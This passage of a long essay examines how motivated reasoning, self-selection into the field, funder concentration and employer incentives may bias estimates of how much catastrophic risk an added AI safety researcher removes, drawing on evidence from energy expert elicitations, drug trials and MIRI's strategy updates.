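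A training program for safety researchers could improve on this guess. If it had more good applicants than places, it could choose among equally promising applicants by lottery, then ask both those admitted and those turned away a year later how valuable they think the field is. Those admitted would also have learned more about AI safety, so the difference between the two groups' average estimates would be an upper limit on the effect of motivated reasoning only if that knowledge hadn't lowered their estimates.

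### Many small choices

A cost-effectiveness estimate depends on many judgment calls, and wanting a particular result can bias each of them. A consultant who worked in the 1990s for a startup developing a medical device later described how this had happened to them. The company was honest, never pressured the consultant, and didn't ask to see papers before publication. But it paid well and provided good dinners and trips to pleasant places. The consultant published a cost-effectiveness analysis that they believed at the time was objective. About ten years after the work ended, they reread it and found that at almost every decision, "I had shaded things in favor of the device." Each estimate was reasonable on its own, so the peer reviewers had noticed nothing, but the paper's base case was closer to a best case.

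Small biases matter this much because the inputs are multiplied together. The enthusiast described earlier went from 6.6 to 33 microdooms by making four choices that each raised the estimate by 50%. If the enthusiast also assumes that the recruit will get 50% more done than the average researcher, the five choices multiply the estimate by 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, raising it to 50 microdooms.

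The table shows the combined effect of other amounts of shading.

| Each choice raises the result by | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 9.3 times | 87 times |
| 50% | 7.6 times | 58 times | 3,325 times |

Even a short formula can involve more than five choices. To settle on a baseline risk, for example, someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, which years to include and whose forecasts to trust.

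Random errors of the same size would distort the result much less, because some would raise it and others would lower it. If each of five choices were equally likely to multiply or divide the result by 1.5, the result would be off by a factor of 1.5 in 20 of the 32 possible combinations, and 7.6 times too high in only one.

A reviewer who checks only whether each input is defensible on its own will therefore miss the problem, as the consultant's reviewers did. It would be better to record which way each choice leans. If ten out of ten lean toward the conclusion the analyst was hoping for, chance is a poor explanation. The cause may be wishful thinking, or the analyst may have chosen optimistic values throughout because they believe that research usually succeeds.

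### A critique from inside the movement

In 2021 a researcher at Rethink Priorities argued that motivated reasoning is probably common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied many recruits to AI safety. In the researcher's experience, nearly every group that sees itself as doing good, from public health to climate campaigning, lets its hopes affect its conclusions. The researcher therefore argued that people should expect the same of effective altruists until they see evidence against it.

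The author then gave reasons to expect the movement to do worse than average. Its members often have strong ideological reasons to favor an answer before they study the question, and they rarely get clear feedback when they are wrong. People who argue that jobs at its organizations are valuable tend to have those jobs, so selection makes the bias worse. The author admitted that this list left out features in the movement's favor, such as its habit of vigorous debate.

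If the argument is right, errors in the movement's estimates should mostly favor the conclusion the organization wanted, and closer reanalysis should usually lower an estimate. Finding errors is not enough to support the argument, since careless people with no preferred answer also make them.

Some of the evidence came from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity and had made two assumptions that made those pledges look more valuable. To value future donations in today's money, it had used a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, while other organizations in the movement implied rates of 10 to 20 percent. A donation due in ten years keeps 71 percent of its value at 3.5 percent, but only 39 percent at 10 percent. The organization had also assumed that 5 percent of members would stop giving each year, which later looked too optimistic.

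The author found that errors critics had identified in the work of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, leaned the same way. A study of the cost of growing meat from cells, funded by a group that promotes such meat, was much more favorable than an earlier study from a more skeptical source. An outside review also lowered the cost-effectiveness estimate of a charity that prepares for global food disasters. As far as the author knew, it was very rare for an organization in the movement to evaluate its own work and conclude that it wasn't worth the money.

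The author claimed only that these examples were consistent with widespread motivated reasoning. Because the author had looked for such cases and wanted to find them, the evidence was selected. When a reader objected that this made the examples weak evidence, the author agreed but said the theoretical part of the critique was stronger. The author thought the critique as a whole gave strong evidence of some motivated reasoning in the movement, but only raised the possibility that it was common. A proper test would examine all of the movement's impact assessments, or a representative sample, and record whether errors more often overstate or understate impact.

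Even that test would be inconclusive, because both predictions can come true without wishful thinking. Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest estimates will be too high on average even if everyone who made them was impartial, and people are most likely to check those. Closer study should then lower them and find errors mostly in the project's favor. To detect motivated reasoning, someone would have to show that the same analysts lean toward choices that raise their estimates for projects they hope will succeed, but not for the rest.

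Readers also offered counterexamples. An employee of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote that they had examined several AI-related projects and found each one nearly as likely to do harm as good. Another reader pointed to the Center for Applied Rationality, which had dropped large parts of its early teaching after deciding that the material achieved little. These cases show that insiders can reach unwelcome conclusions, but not how often they do, since the readers were also choosing examples to make a point.

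### Judging what would have happened anyway

A researcher's replaceability depends on what would have happened if they had not joined the field, which nobody can observe. Researchers see their own results but not what the runner-up for the job would have done. An organization that recruits for the field has the same problem when it estimates how many of its recruits would have joined anyway.

In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours describes how it overestimated its own impact. The organization gives career advice to people who want to do good, and it regards AI safety as probably the most pressing problem to work on. Its 2018 review listed career changes that it believed it had caused. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then asked in more detail what some of the people behind the most valuable changes would have done without the organization. Some gave it a significantly smaller role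 than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organization's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

80,000 Hours re-examined its records and found that five career changes in its highest category didn't meet a stricter standard. It concluded that it had been too ready to believe it had changed someone's career, especially when the person already knew others in the effective altruism movement who might have led them to the same job. It also found that when it had only sped up a change that would have happened anyway, it hadn't properly subtracted the skills and contacts the person would have gained by waiting. Its treatment of opportunity costs had probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was, and its case studies often sounded more optimistic than it had intended.

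Most of these errors favored the organization, as the 2021 critique predicts. But 80,000 Hours had relied partly on what people told it, and some of them answered differently when Cotra questioned them more closely. These people had no obvious stake in the organization's rating, though they may have been grateful to 80,000 Hours. Perhaps they had never thought hard about what they would have done otherwise.

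An experiment with business owners suggests that people are bad at estimating what would have happened otherwise, even when their own reputation isn't at stake. For *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals*, McKenzie (2018) surveyed participants in a large business plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. He asked winners what their chance of running a firm, their number of employees and their sales would have been if they had lost, and asked losers the same questions about winning. Because the competition was an experiment with a control group, he could compare each group's answers with what had happened to the other group.

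Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Losers judged the effect on survival fairly accurately but overestimated the effect on growth. The answers also didn't help identify which kinds of participants benefited most.

Vanity doesn't explain this pattern well. A winner who wanted to look good would have credited their own ability and played down the prize, and the losers had no success to take credit for. McKenzie's participants judged the effect of money they had received or missed, not how much a field would lose without one of its researchers. Still, the results are a reason to doubt any survey that asks safety researchers how much of their work would have happened without them, even if they answer honestly.

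Some career changes may also do harm. The 2021 critique suggested being at most 75 percent confident that a change inspired by such an organization is for the better. If three quarters of changes help and each of the rest does as much harm as a helpful one does good, the net benefit is half what it would be if all of them helped. The 75 percent figure was made up, but so is the 100 percent assumed by an estimate that counts every recruit as a gain.

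### Wanting the work to matter

A few people have described this wish in themselves. One writer with a background in mathematics and computer science had considered working in AI safety and then noticed how well the idea suited them. They could already get money, enjoyment and respect from their skills. "The only thing left for me to desire is cosmic significance," they wrote, and preventing the end of humanity would provide it. They concluded that most of their belief in the danger came from biased thinking, including this wish, and became much more skeptical of the field.

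The same writer thought there was a good argument that the probability of AI safety work being effective is below 10⁻⁵⁰, but admitted that their draft of it was very rough. That probability would make the whole field worth less than 10⁻⁴⁴ microdooms. Nobody knows enough about the future of technology to justify a number that small. The writer had found a real reason to distrust one estimate but replaced it with another that was no better supported.

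A second writer, who had spent about six months getting more involved in effective altruism, had once used rough cost-benefit reasoning to excuse eating more animal products and being short with people, arguing that this left more energy for important work. Nearly all of these calculations came out the way the writer wanted. The writer worried that people who care about the far future were doing the same when they defended a project by saying it had a small chance of making a very good future more likely.

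One reader replied that the reasoning fails by its own standard, because a person who accepts it still has to find the project that raises the chance most. That is correct, but the writer worried that people stop looking once they have a respectable argument for what they already wanted to do. Two accounts can't show how common this is, and people who have come to doubt a cause are more likely to write about their motives than people who are content with it.

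### Criticism and its limits

Many members of the movement upvoted the 2021 critique, and some praised its author, which defenders can cite as evidence that the movement invites criticism. But one reader had noticed an urge to upvote any substantive criticism, partly because being self-critical was part of the group's identity, and wondered whether the same points would have been as well received from a hostile outsider.

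The experiments only partly support this defense. People who expect to justify their views reason more carefully in some tasks, so researchers who expect colleagues to question an estimate may take more care over it. But the debaters faced skilled opponents who wanted to prove them wrong, and most of the gap remained after an hour. Schwardmann and colleagues note that tournaments are unusually competitive and that people who are trying to agree might do better. Criticism also works best when someone can show that a claim is wrong, but critics of a tractability estimate can usually offer only another guess.

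AI safety researchers may want their field to be valuable, but that doesn't make their estimates of its value wrong. Cancer researchers also want their work to matter, and some of it does. Someone who rejects an estimate only because its author wanted it to be high has not found anything wrong with it.

A safety researcher's motives affect how much weight their word deserves. If they give an argument that others can check, readers can judge it without knowing what the researcher hopes is true. But when a researcher says that doubling the field would remove 5 percent of the risk because that seems about right, their judgment is the only evidence, and anything that might have biased it is a reason to give it less weight.

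## How funders and employers affect the estimates

AI safety researchers who estimate marginal risk reduction are also estimating the value of their employer's work. The employer can cite an estimate that one more researcher averts 50 microdooms in its next grant application, whereas an estimate of 0.05 may lead someone to ask why the organization exists. How much this biases the estimates depends on who pays the researchers and what the payer wants.

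### Who pays for the work

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

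The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people post proposals and donors fund them. Many of its figures for other funders are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
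| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's share is 72 percent in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026. Its own narrower figure of $351 million would make the 2025 share 69 percent. Some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other. Moskovitz also supplies about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 total. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is especially uncertain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes defenses against biological and cyber attacks, but by November it hadn't published a list of the grants.

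Governments and AI companies also pay for safety research, but there is no comparable total for either. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million, with contributions from foundations and from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, a joint program of two federal agencies offers university teams about $1.5 million each. The AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with a little over $10 million, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million of it. Nvidia has promised computing time that it values at $250 million over five years.

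The largest omission from these figures is AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. If the companies employed 300 safety researchers at a full cost of $1 million each, they would spend $300 million a year, and including that would lower Coefficient's share of the 2025 total from 72 to 47 percent. Both inputs are invented, but they illustrate how Coefficient could provide most of the grant money without paying for most of the research.

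Coefficient Giving acknowledges the problem in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which describes it and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asks other donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. The article adds that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. They can't all achieve this while one funder supplies more than half of the grants, unless they find a lot of money elsewhere, such as from governments.

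More of the money may soon come from people who own shares in AI companies. According to an informal estimate on an online forum, Anthropic's founders, employees and sympathetic investors have pledged or intend to donate $100 to $200 billion, though the founders' pledges aren't legally binding. These donors would have a financial interest in one of the companies whose products safety researchers study. Coefficient has started investing in for-profit AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity so that its policy grants stay independent of the companies' success.

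### How money can change the answers

Researchers may unknowingly come to share the views of whoever pays them, which is a form of motivated reasoning. Making a survey anonymous doesn't remove this bias, because the researchers believe what they say.

Some respondents may give answers they don't believe because they expect the survey to influence how funders spend money. For example, when people at a summit said that the field lacked talent more than anything else, their answers could have helped them get money for hiring, whether or not they were right. Anonymity doesn't prevent this, since anonymous answers still count toward the result.

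A few such respondents can shift a survey's result. Suppose 50 people answer and ten of them multiply their honest estimate by ten. The geometric mean rises by a factor of 1.6. If the ten's honest estimates were like everyone else's, the ordinary average nearly triples.

*Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* (Diaz Anadon, Bosetti et al., 2012) asked 30 American and 30 European nuclear specialists what nuclear power would cost in 2030 under different levels of government spending on research in their field. Almost all of them recommended a large increase in that spending, generally to two or three times the level at the time, but most expected the extra research to have only a modest effect on cost. They thought it would do more for safety, waste management and the efficient use of uranium.

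Nearly all the nuclear researchers in the group recommended more spending on their own field, while expecting little reduction in the cost of electricity, the result that is easiest to measure. They may have been right that the field deserved more money, and if they had answered only to attract it, they would probably have promised cheaper electricity. But since they recommended more spending despite expecting so little improvement in that result, such a recommendation is weak evidence that the research is good value.

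Funders can also bias a survey without changing anyone's answer, by choosing whom to support. In the earlier model, people's honest estimates center on the true value of 1 microdoom, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Suppose a funder believes the true value is 20 and supports only those people whose estimates are within a factor of three of that, from about 7 to 60. A survey of its grantees would give a geometric mean of about 16 microdooms. If the funder believed the true value was 0.2 and used the same rule, the survey would give about 0.22. In both cases the grantees would largely agree with each other and with the funder, and a reader might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

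No real funder uses a rule this crude, but grantmaking does depend on the judgment of a few people. A typical grant from Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Its staff also look for people to start new projects, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that they closed an open call for applications to free up time for that search.

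*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. If there were several large funders with different views, a researcher turned down by one could go to another, and the surveyed field would include a wider range of estimates. The comparison isn't exact, because the other funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026.

Grantees can lose funding because of what they say. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it found some of the recipient's public statements objectionable. A low estimate of the field's value would not necessarily have the same effect. The news outlet Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient, yet it published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a long article arguing that a tight circle of donors and researchers may mistake groupthink for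 truth.

An experiment could measure the strategic part of the bias. Survey organizers could tell a random half of respondents that a large funder will use their answers to set its budget, and tell the other half that their answers are for a study of forecasting. The organizers wouldn't need to deceive anyone if they used each half's answers as described. Any difference between the two averages beyond chance would come from how respondents expected their answers to be used. The experiment wouldn't detect sincere bias, because both halves would share it.

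### Incentives by type of employer

Data comparing the estimates of people with different employers are lacking, so the directions below come from reasoning about incentives.

A researcher at a grant-funded nonprofit benefits if the risk looks large and research looks useful. If they raise both baseline risk and tractability by half in the per-doubling example, the result rises from 13 microdooms to about 30. They also have an incentive to believe that few other people could do their job, which would raise the estimate further.

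A safety researcher at an AI company also gains if research looks useful, but often owns shares in the company and has motives to think the danger is manageable. If the danger were extreme, they might have to question whether they should work there. Suppose they put baseline risk at 10 percent instead of 20 and tractability at 10 percent instead of 5. The errors cancel, and the result is still 13 microdooms. A survey that collected only the final number would miss this bias, so surveys should collect estimates of baseline risk and tractability separately.

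Company employees also face limits on what they can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher at the company said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and describe one company. They also concern publications, so an employee could still give a high estimate of the risk in an anonymous survey.

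Several AI company leaders have warned that AI could be catastrophic. Transformer argues that such warnings can serve a company's interests, because the leaders also say that a responsible developer must build the technology before a careless one does. An employee who accepts the leaders' argument can believe that the baseline risk is high and still want their employer to grow.

Tenured professors have less at stake, since they keep their salary if interest in AI safety collapses. But they still need grants and students, and two academics quoted in Transformer say one branch of safety research is popular partly because "Funders need grant recipients." A professor in another part of computer science may have an incentive to undervalue safety research if it competes with their own subject for money and students. Staff at a government safety institute need the risk to look serious enough to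 justify the institute, but they may also avoid conclusions that would embarrass ministers who want AI companies to invest.

Funders also have a stake, because their staff have spent years and a great deal of money on the assumption that safety research works. In its 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient Giving claimed that it can typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It gave reasons, such as the benefits of having varied donors, but no calculation. Donors should treat such a figure in a request for money as they would a grantee's estimate of its own impact.

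### Experts on energy research

The closest measured parallel comes from energy policy. Governments want to know how much cheaper a technology would become if they spent more on research. They can't work this out from past data, so they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from specialists. Each expert typically gives middle, best-case and worst-case estimates of the technology's cost in 2030 for several levels of public research spending. Because the experts work in universities, industry and the public sector, researchers can check whether the estimates vary with where the experts work.

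*The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combines three expert surveys from the United States and Europe. Industry experts' estimates of the future cost of nuclear power were 32 percent higher than academics' estimates, and public-sector experts' estimates were 14 percent higher. On average, the experts thought that doubling public research spending would cut costs by 8 percent. The estimated effect of research spending was a quarter larger after adjusting for differences between the experts, the technologies and the survey designs.

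People in the nuclear industry were less hopeful about its costs than academics were, the opposite of what one would expect if employees always talked up their employer's product. They may know more about what goes wrong during construction. They might also want costs to look high to justify subsidies. Incentives could explain either result, so an explanation based on them tells us little until someone states in advance which result it predicts.

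The pattern doesn't hold for other technologies. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues, 2015) combined five elicitations on solar power with 65 experts, 39 of them in the main analysis. The experts' type of employer made no clear difference to their middle estimates.

*Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) drew on 16 elicitations and 169 experts, covering nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass and carbon capture. According to the working-paper version, academics gave more optimistic best cases than industry experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, but more pessimistic ones for biofuels. Academics were also less confident. The gap between their best and worst cases, relative to their middle estimate,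 was about 12 percent wider. The survey method had a larger effect on this gap than the employer did. Experts who answered in person gave ranges about 33 percent wider than those who answered by mail or online.

These differences are small compared with the disagreements about AI safety. If employers shifted estimates of marginal risk reduction by 32 percent, the largest gap for nuclear costs, an estimate of 13 microdooms would become 17. That change is tiny compared with the 33-fold overestimate that selection produces in the model of honest entrants.

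The gaps are probably larger in AI safety, because energy experts start from known prices and anyone can check their forecasts in 2030, whereas no price or past result limits an estimate of tractability. The energy experts had also all specialized in the technology they were judging, so comparing them by employer would not reveal a bias they all shared. Comparing safety researchers at nonprofits, companies and universities would have the same problem.

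The main model in Nemet and colleagues also assumes that research spending has the same effect on every type of expert's forecast, so it can't show whether academics, who would receive much of the money, expect more from that spending than industry experts do. The same data could probably show whether they do. The equivalent question in AI safety is whether grantees give higher estimates of tractability.

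### What drug trials add

Medicine has far more evidence on how funding affects research. The 2017 edition of Cochrane's review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers included more than 8,000 trials.

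Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. The review rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of trials with mixed funding. Companies may choose to test the drugs they already have most reason to believe in, which could produce part of such a gap without any distortion.

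Standard checks for bias didn't explain the difference Cochrane found. Sponsored trials were no worse at assigning patients at random, and they more often adequately concealed which treatment patients received. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as choosing the question, design and analysis, and deciding which results to publish and how to describe them.

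An AI safety funder could pay for tests of a promising safety method but not for attempts to show that such methods fail. The resulting set of papers would be favorable even if every experiment were sound, and people who estimated tractability from those papers would overestimate it.

The size of the effect in drug trials can't be applied to AI safety. The figure of 1.27 describes how often a result is favorable, so it can't be used to correct an estimate in microdooms. The review also couldn't combine the sizes of the drugs' benefits, because the papers reported them too differently. Drug research has a large group of independent trials for comparison, whereas few people could study AI safety full time without money from a foundation, company, university or government with an interest in it.

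A charitable foundation doesn't profit directly when safety research looks useful, as a drug company does when its product looks good. An AI company that tests its own models is much more like the drug company, and the worry is that it will understate the danger. The medical evidence on whether sponsors understate harms is weak. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms, and their combined result is consistent with sponsored studies reporting favorable findings anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93 times as often as independent ones.

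### Whether safety work pays

People in the field often reply that nobody becomes an AI safety researcher to get rich. In an online discussion of extinction forecasts, one commenter said there are at least a thousand better ways to become rich and famous. Another answered that safety researchers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high. A third doubted the point about job security, since people with these skills can easily find other work, but found the point about status more reasonable.

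The reply is weaker in 2026 than it was. The funding in the table more than triples in a year. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for talent, and it has committed $160 million to a single new research organization, Resolution. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, offers grants of up to $200,000 to those who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time. These budgets and offers don't show what a typical researcher earns, but they suggest that people don't have to accept poverty to work in the field.

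Whether safety work counts as well paid also depends on the alternative. Transformer reports that the average computer science PhD student receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A student who joins a company's safety team at a salary near that median earns about five times as much, and may also receive shares. An engineer who leaves such a company for a nonprofit may take a large pay cut. The reply that safety researchers give up money to do this work therefore holds for the engineer but not for the student, though a survey would count both as AI safety researchers.

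Even people who took a pay cut can have a lot to lose if the field turns out to matter less than they thought. An engineer with in-demand skills could find another job within months, but a senior researcher or the head of a nonprofit would lose an organization, a reputation and influence that have little value elsewhere. Funders and journalists are most likely to ask these senior people what safety research achieves.

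Higher pay would weaken the entry filter described earlier, but it would also give everyone in the field a good salary to protect.

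## Why insiders may undervalue their field

Some of the lowest estimates of what AI safety research can achieve come from people who have spent decades on the problem and think an AI catastrophe is very likely. This is despite the fact that people in the field gain from high estimates of its value, and that people who value it highly are more likely to enter it. Marginal risk reduction depends on baseline risk multiplied by tractability, so someone who thinks the risk is very high can still expect little from more research if they think the problem is nearly intractable.

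A person who thinks catastrophe is likely may still value an added safety researcher less than someone who thinks it is unlikely, if they expect the field to do little to reduce the risk. Suppose one survey respondent gives a baseline risk of 80 percent and thinks that doubling the field would remove 0.1 percent of that risk, while a second gives a baseline of 5 percent and thinks that doubling would remove 10 percent of it. Doubling the field would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points by the first respondent's estimates and 0.5 by the second's. In a field of 1,100 people, assuming nobody else would have taken the added researcher's place, that comes to about 1 microdoom per added researcher for the first respondent and 6.6 for the second.

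### Why high risk and low tractability go together

Someone who thinks that controlling advanced AI is extremely hard will estimate a high baseline risk, because they expect researchers to fail, and low tractability, because they expect extra researchers to fail too.

How much a larger field would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on the baseline risk. Suppose that doubling the field raises the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 10 percent, whatever those odds are. If the baseline risk is 50 percent, the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.1:1, and the risk falls to 47.6 percent. If the baseline risk is 99 percent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1.1:99, and the risk falls only to 98.9 percent.

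| Baseline risk | Share of the risk removed per doubling | Microdooms per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 5.7 |
| 20% | 7.4% | 19 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 31 |
| 80% | 2.0% | 21 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.3 |

In this model, a group that puts the risk at 80 percent when it is actually 20 percent still values a researcher almost correctly. But a group that puts it at 99 percent when it is actually 50 percent undervalues a researcher by a factor of 24. Nobody knows whether a doubling changes the odds by a constant factor, but the usual calculators also rely on a strong assumption. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), the student calculation described earlier, lets users change the baseline risk while tractability stays fixed, so entering a higher risk always gives a higher value.

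A high estimate of risk can also reduce the value of each microdoom. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, starts by assuming that every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r) ÷ r, which equals the value of four centuries if r is 20 percent and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1 percent. Lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount f adds f × v ÷ r, so a microdoom is worth 100 times as much when r is 0.2 percent as when it is 20 percent.

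If the two respondents expect their risk estimates of 80 and 5 percent to apply in every century, baseline risk cancels out of the comparison. That leaves only their tractability estimates of 0.1 and 10 percent, so the less worried respondent values a researcher 100 times as much as the other does, instead of six times. The main exception is what the paper calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The paper expresses doubt about it. Someone who thinks humanity has to get through the danger from AI only once believes something similar, and for them a microdoom keeps its full value.

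*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes a related argument about incentives. In its economic models, the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it. Neither argument should change researchers' estimates in microdooms, but both could lower their answers to a survey asking how worthwhile a safety career is.

### People who join because the problem is hard

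Someone who thinks AI safety research will probably fail can still have a good reason to join the field. Averting one microdoom is worth about $40 million in donations to global health charities, so an engineer who could donate $10,000 a year for 40 years would do as much good by averting a hundredth of a microdoom instead.

If everyone used that threshold, the entry filter would hardly matter. In the model of honest entrants, lowering the threshold from 10 microdooms to 0.01 lets in 98 percent of the people who consider the career. The geometric mean of their estimates is 1.1, close to the true value of 1, so even a mild downward bias from another source would make the field undervalue itself. But presumably far fewer than 98 percent of those who consider the career enter it, so most of them must want a larger effect or decide on other grounds.

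The entry filter can also make worried insiders look more pessimistic about research than worried people in general. Suppose that estimates of baseline risk and tractability are unrelated among everyone who considers the career, and vary equally on a logarithmic scale. Among those whose combined estimate passes 10 microdooms, the two have a correlation of about −0.67, because people with a low estimate of one enter only if they have a high estimate of the other. The most worried insiders in this model therefore tend to have the least faith in research, even though entrants overvalue the field 33-fold, so finding the same pattern among real insiders would not show that the field undervalues itself.

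### Failures that outsiders don't see

MIRI, whose employee recommended donating to it in 2009, later published a much bleaker view of technical research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that a research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed." In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) called it very unlikely that alignment researchers would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It added that most of the field was working on topics other than the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. MIRI now prioritized policy and public communication over research. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had also become relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt development of the most advanced AI.

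MIRI was not simply promoting its own work when it admitted that its main project had failed. But a low estimate of technical research also suits the institute, because it supports the policy work that MIRI now does. Still, MIRI described its policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us" and merely better than the other plans it knew of. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought that, in the medium to long term, the institute had more to offer in research, and she wanted more technical work in support of safety standards.

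Outsiders mostly see published results, and abandoned projects often produce none. If insiders give lower estimates because they know about these failures, their estimates may be more accurate. Knowing about the failures leads insiders to undervalue research only if they give them too much weight.

One reader of MIRI's update thought the institute had done this. By the reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic ideas. Physicists in the late nineteenth century similarly spent decades searching for the ether because they mistakenly believed in absolute rest, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that belief.

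The strength of this objection depends on how independent the attempts were. Suppose alignment is solvable and each independent attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. Fifteen attempts would all fail 21 percent of the time, so fifteen failures favor the view that the problem is hopeless by almost 5 to 1. If shared assumptions make the fifteen attempts equivalent to three independent ones, they would all fail 73 percent of the time, and the evidence favors hopelessness by only 1.4 to 1. An insider who watched fifteen colleagues fail could easily treat the failures as independent and become more pessimistic than the evidence justifies.

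### Modesty and discouragement

Modest researchers may assume that someone else would have done their work just as well. A researcher who puts their replaceability at 90 percent when it is really 50 percent underestimates their impact by a factor of five. But people also overestimate how much difference something made, as the business owners in McKenzie's experiment did with a prize.

Survey respondents can also give low answers because output is unevenly distributed, rather than because they are modest. Hazem cites figures on Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produce 15 percent of the output, or an average of 0.3 times the overall mean per person. The 2023 calculation assumed a much more uneven field, in which the median answer would be about a ninth of the mean even if everyone reported their own contribution accurately. Survey organizers can avoid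 this by asking about an average added researcher instead of the respondent.

Discouragement could affect even an answer about the average researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in late 2021 that he didn't "actually see a way out through hard work alone." He may have judged the evidence correctly, or years of slow progress may have made him too pessimistic; his statement doesn't show which. One test would be to ask researchers for their tractability estimates before and after a setback that carries no information about tractability, such as losing a grant because a funder ran out of money. A drop would suggest that mood affects the estimates. However, discouraged people are also more likely to quit, so a survey of current researchers misses their low estimates.

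### Safety work that does harm

Some insiders give low estimates because they think safety research can increase the risk. Michael Dickens, who thinks much past safety work sped up AI by making it easier to commercialize, told Hazem in a reply that this was the model's biggest omission. Yudkowsky replied to the same post that even useless work does harm by taking up attention, and that the difficulty is "having the sign of your impact be positive." The student admitted not having thought of this.

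The best-known dispute over speeding up AI is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes a defense of RLHF work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that other methods work nearly as well, that people would have used RLHF anyway as it became more important, and that incidental advances from safety research are a small part of AI progress. The article replies that the harm is much larger than it appears and that merely plausible arguments don't justify advancing AI's capabilities.

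Christiano's second point is an argument from replaceability, which must apply to benefits as well as harms. If others would soon have developed a method anyway, the researchers who developed it first can claim little credit for the safety it brought. An insider who treats the harms of their work as inevitable but takes credit for its benefits will overvalue the work.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* makes a different argument, based on competition between companies. Without regulation, it argues, cautious companies will adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones will ignore them and take the lead. The author considers the premise that caution slows a company down perhaps the weakest. That premise is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about commercialization, since reckless companies have a reason to adopt a safeguard that makes a product easier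 to sell, though each criticism may hold for different research. The author recommends more spending on policy and advocacy, so even if the argument is right, it lowers the value of a technical recruit but not of a policy recruit.

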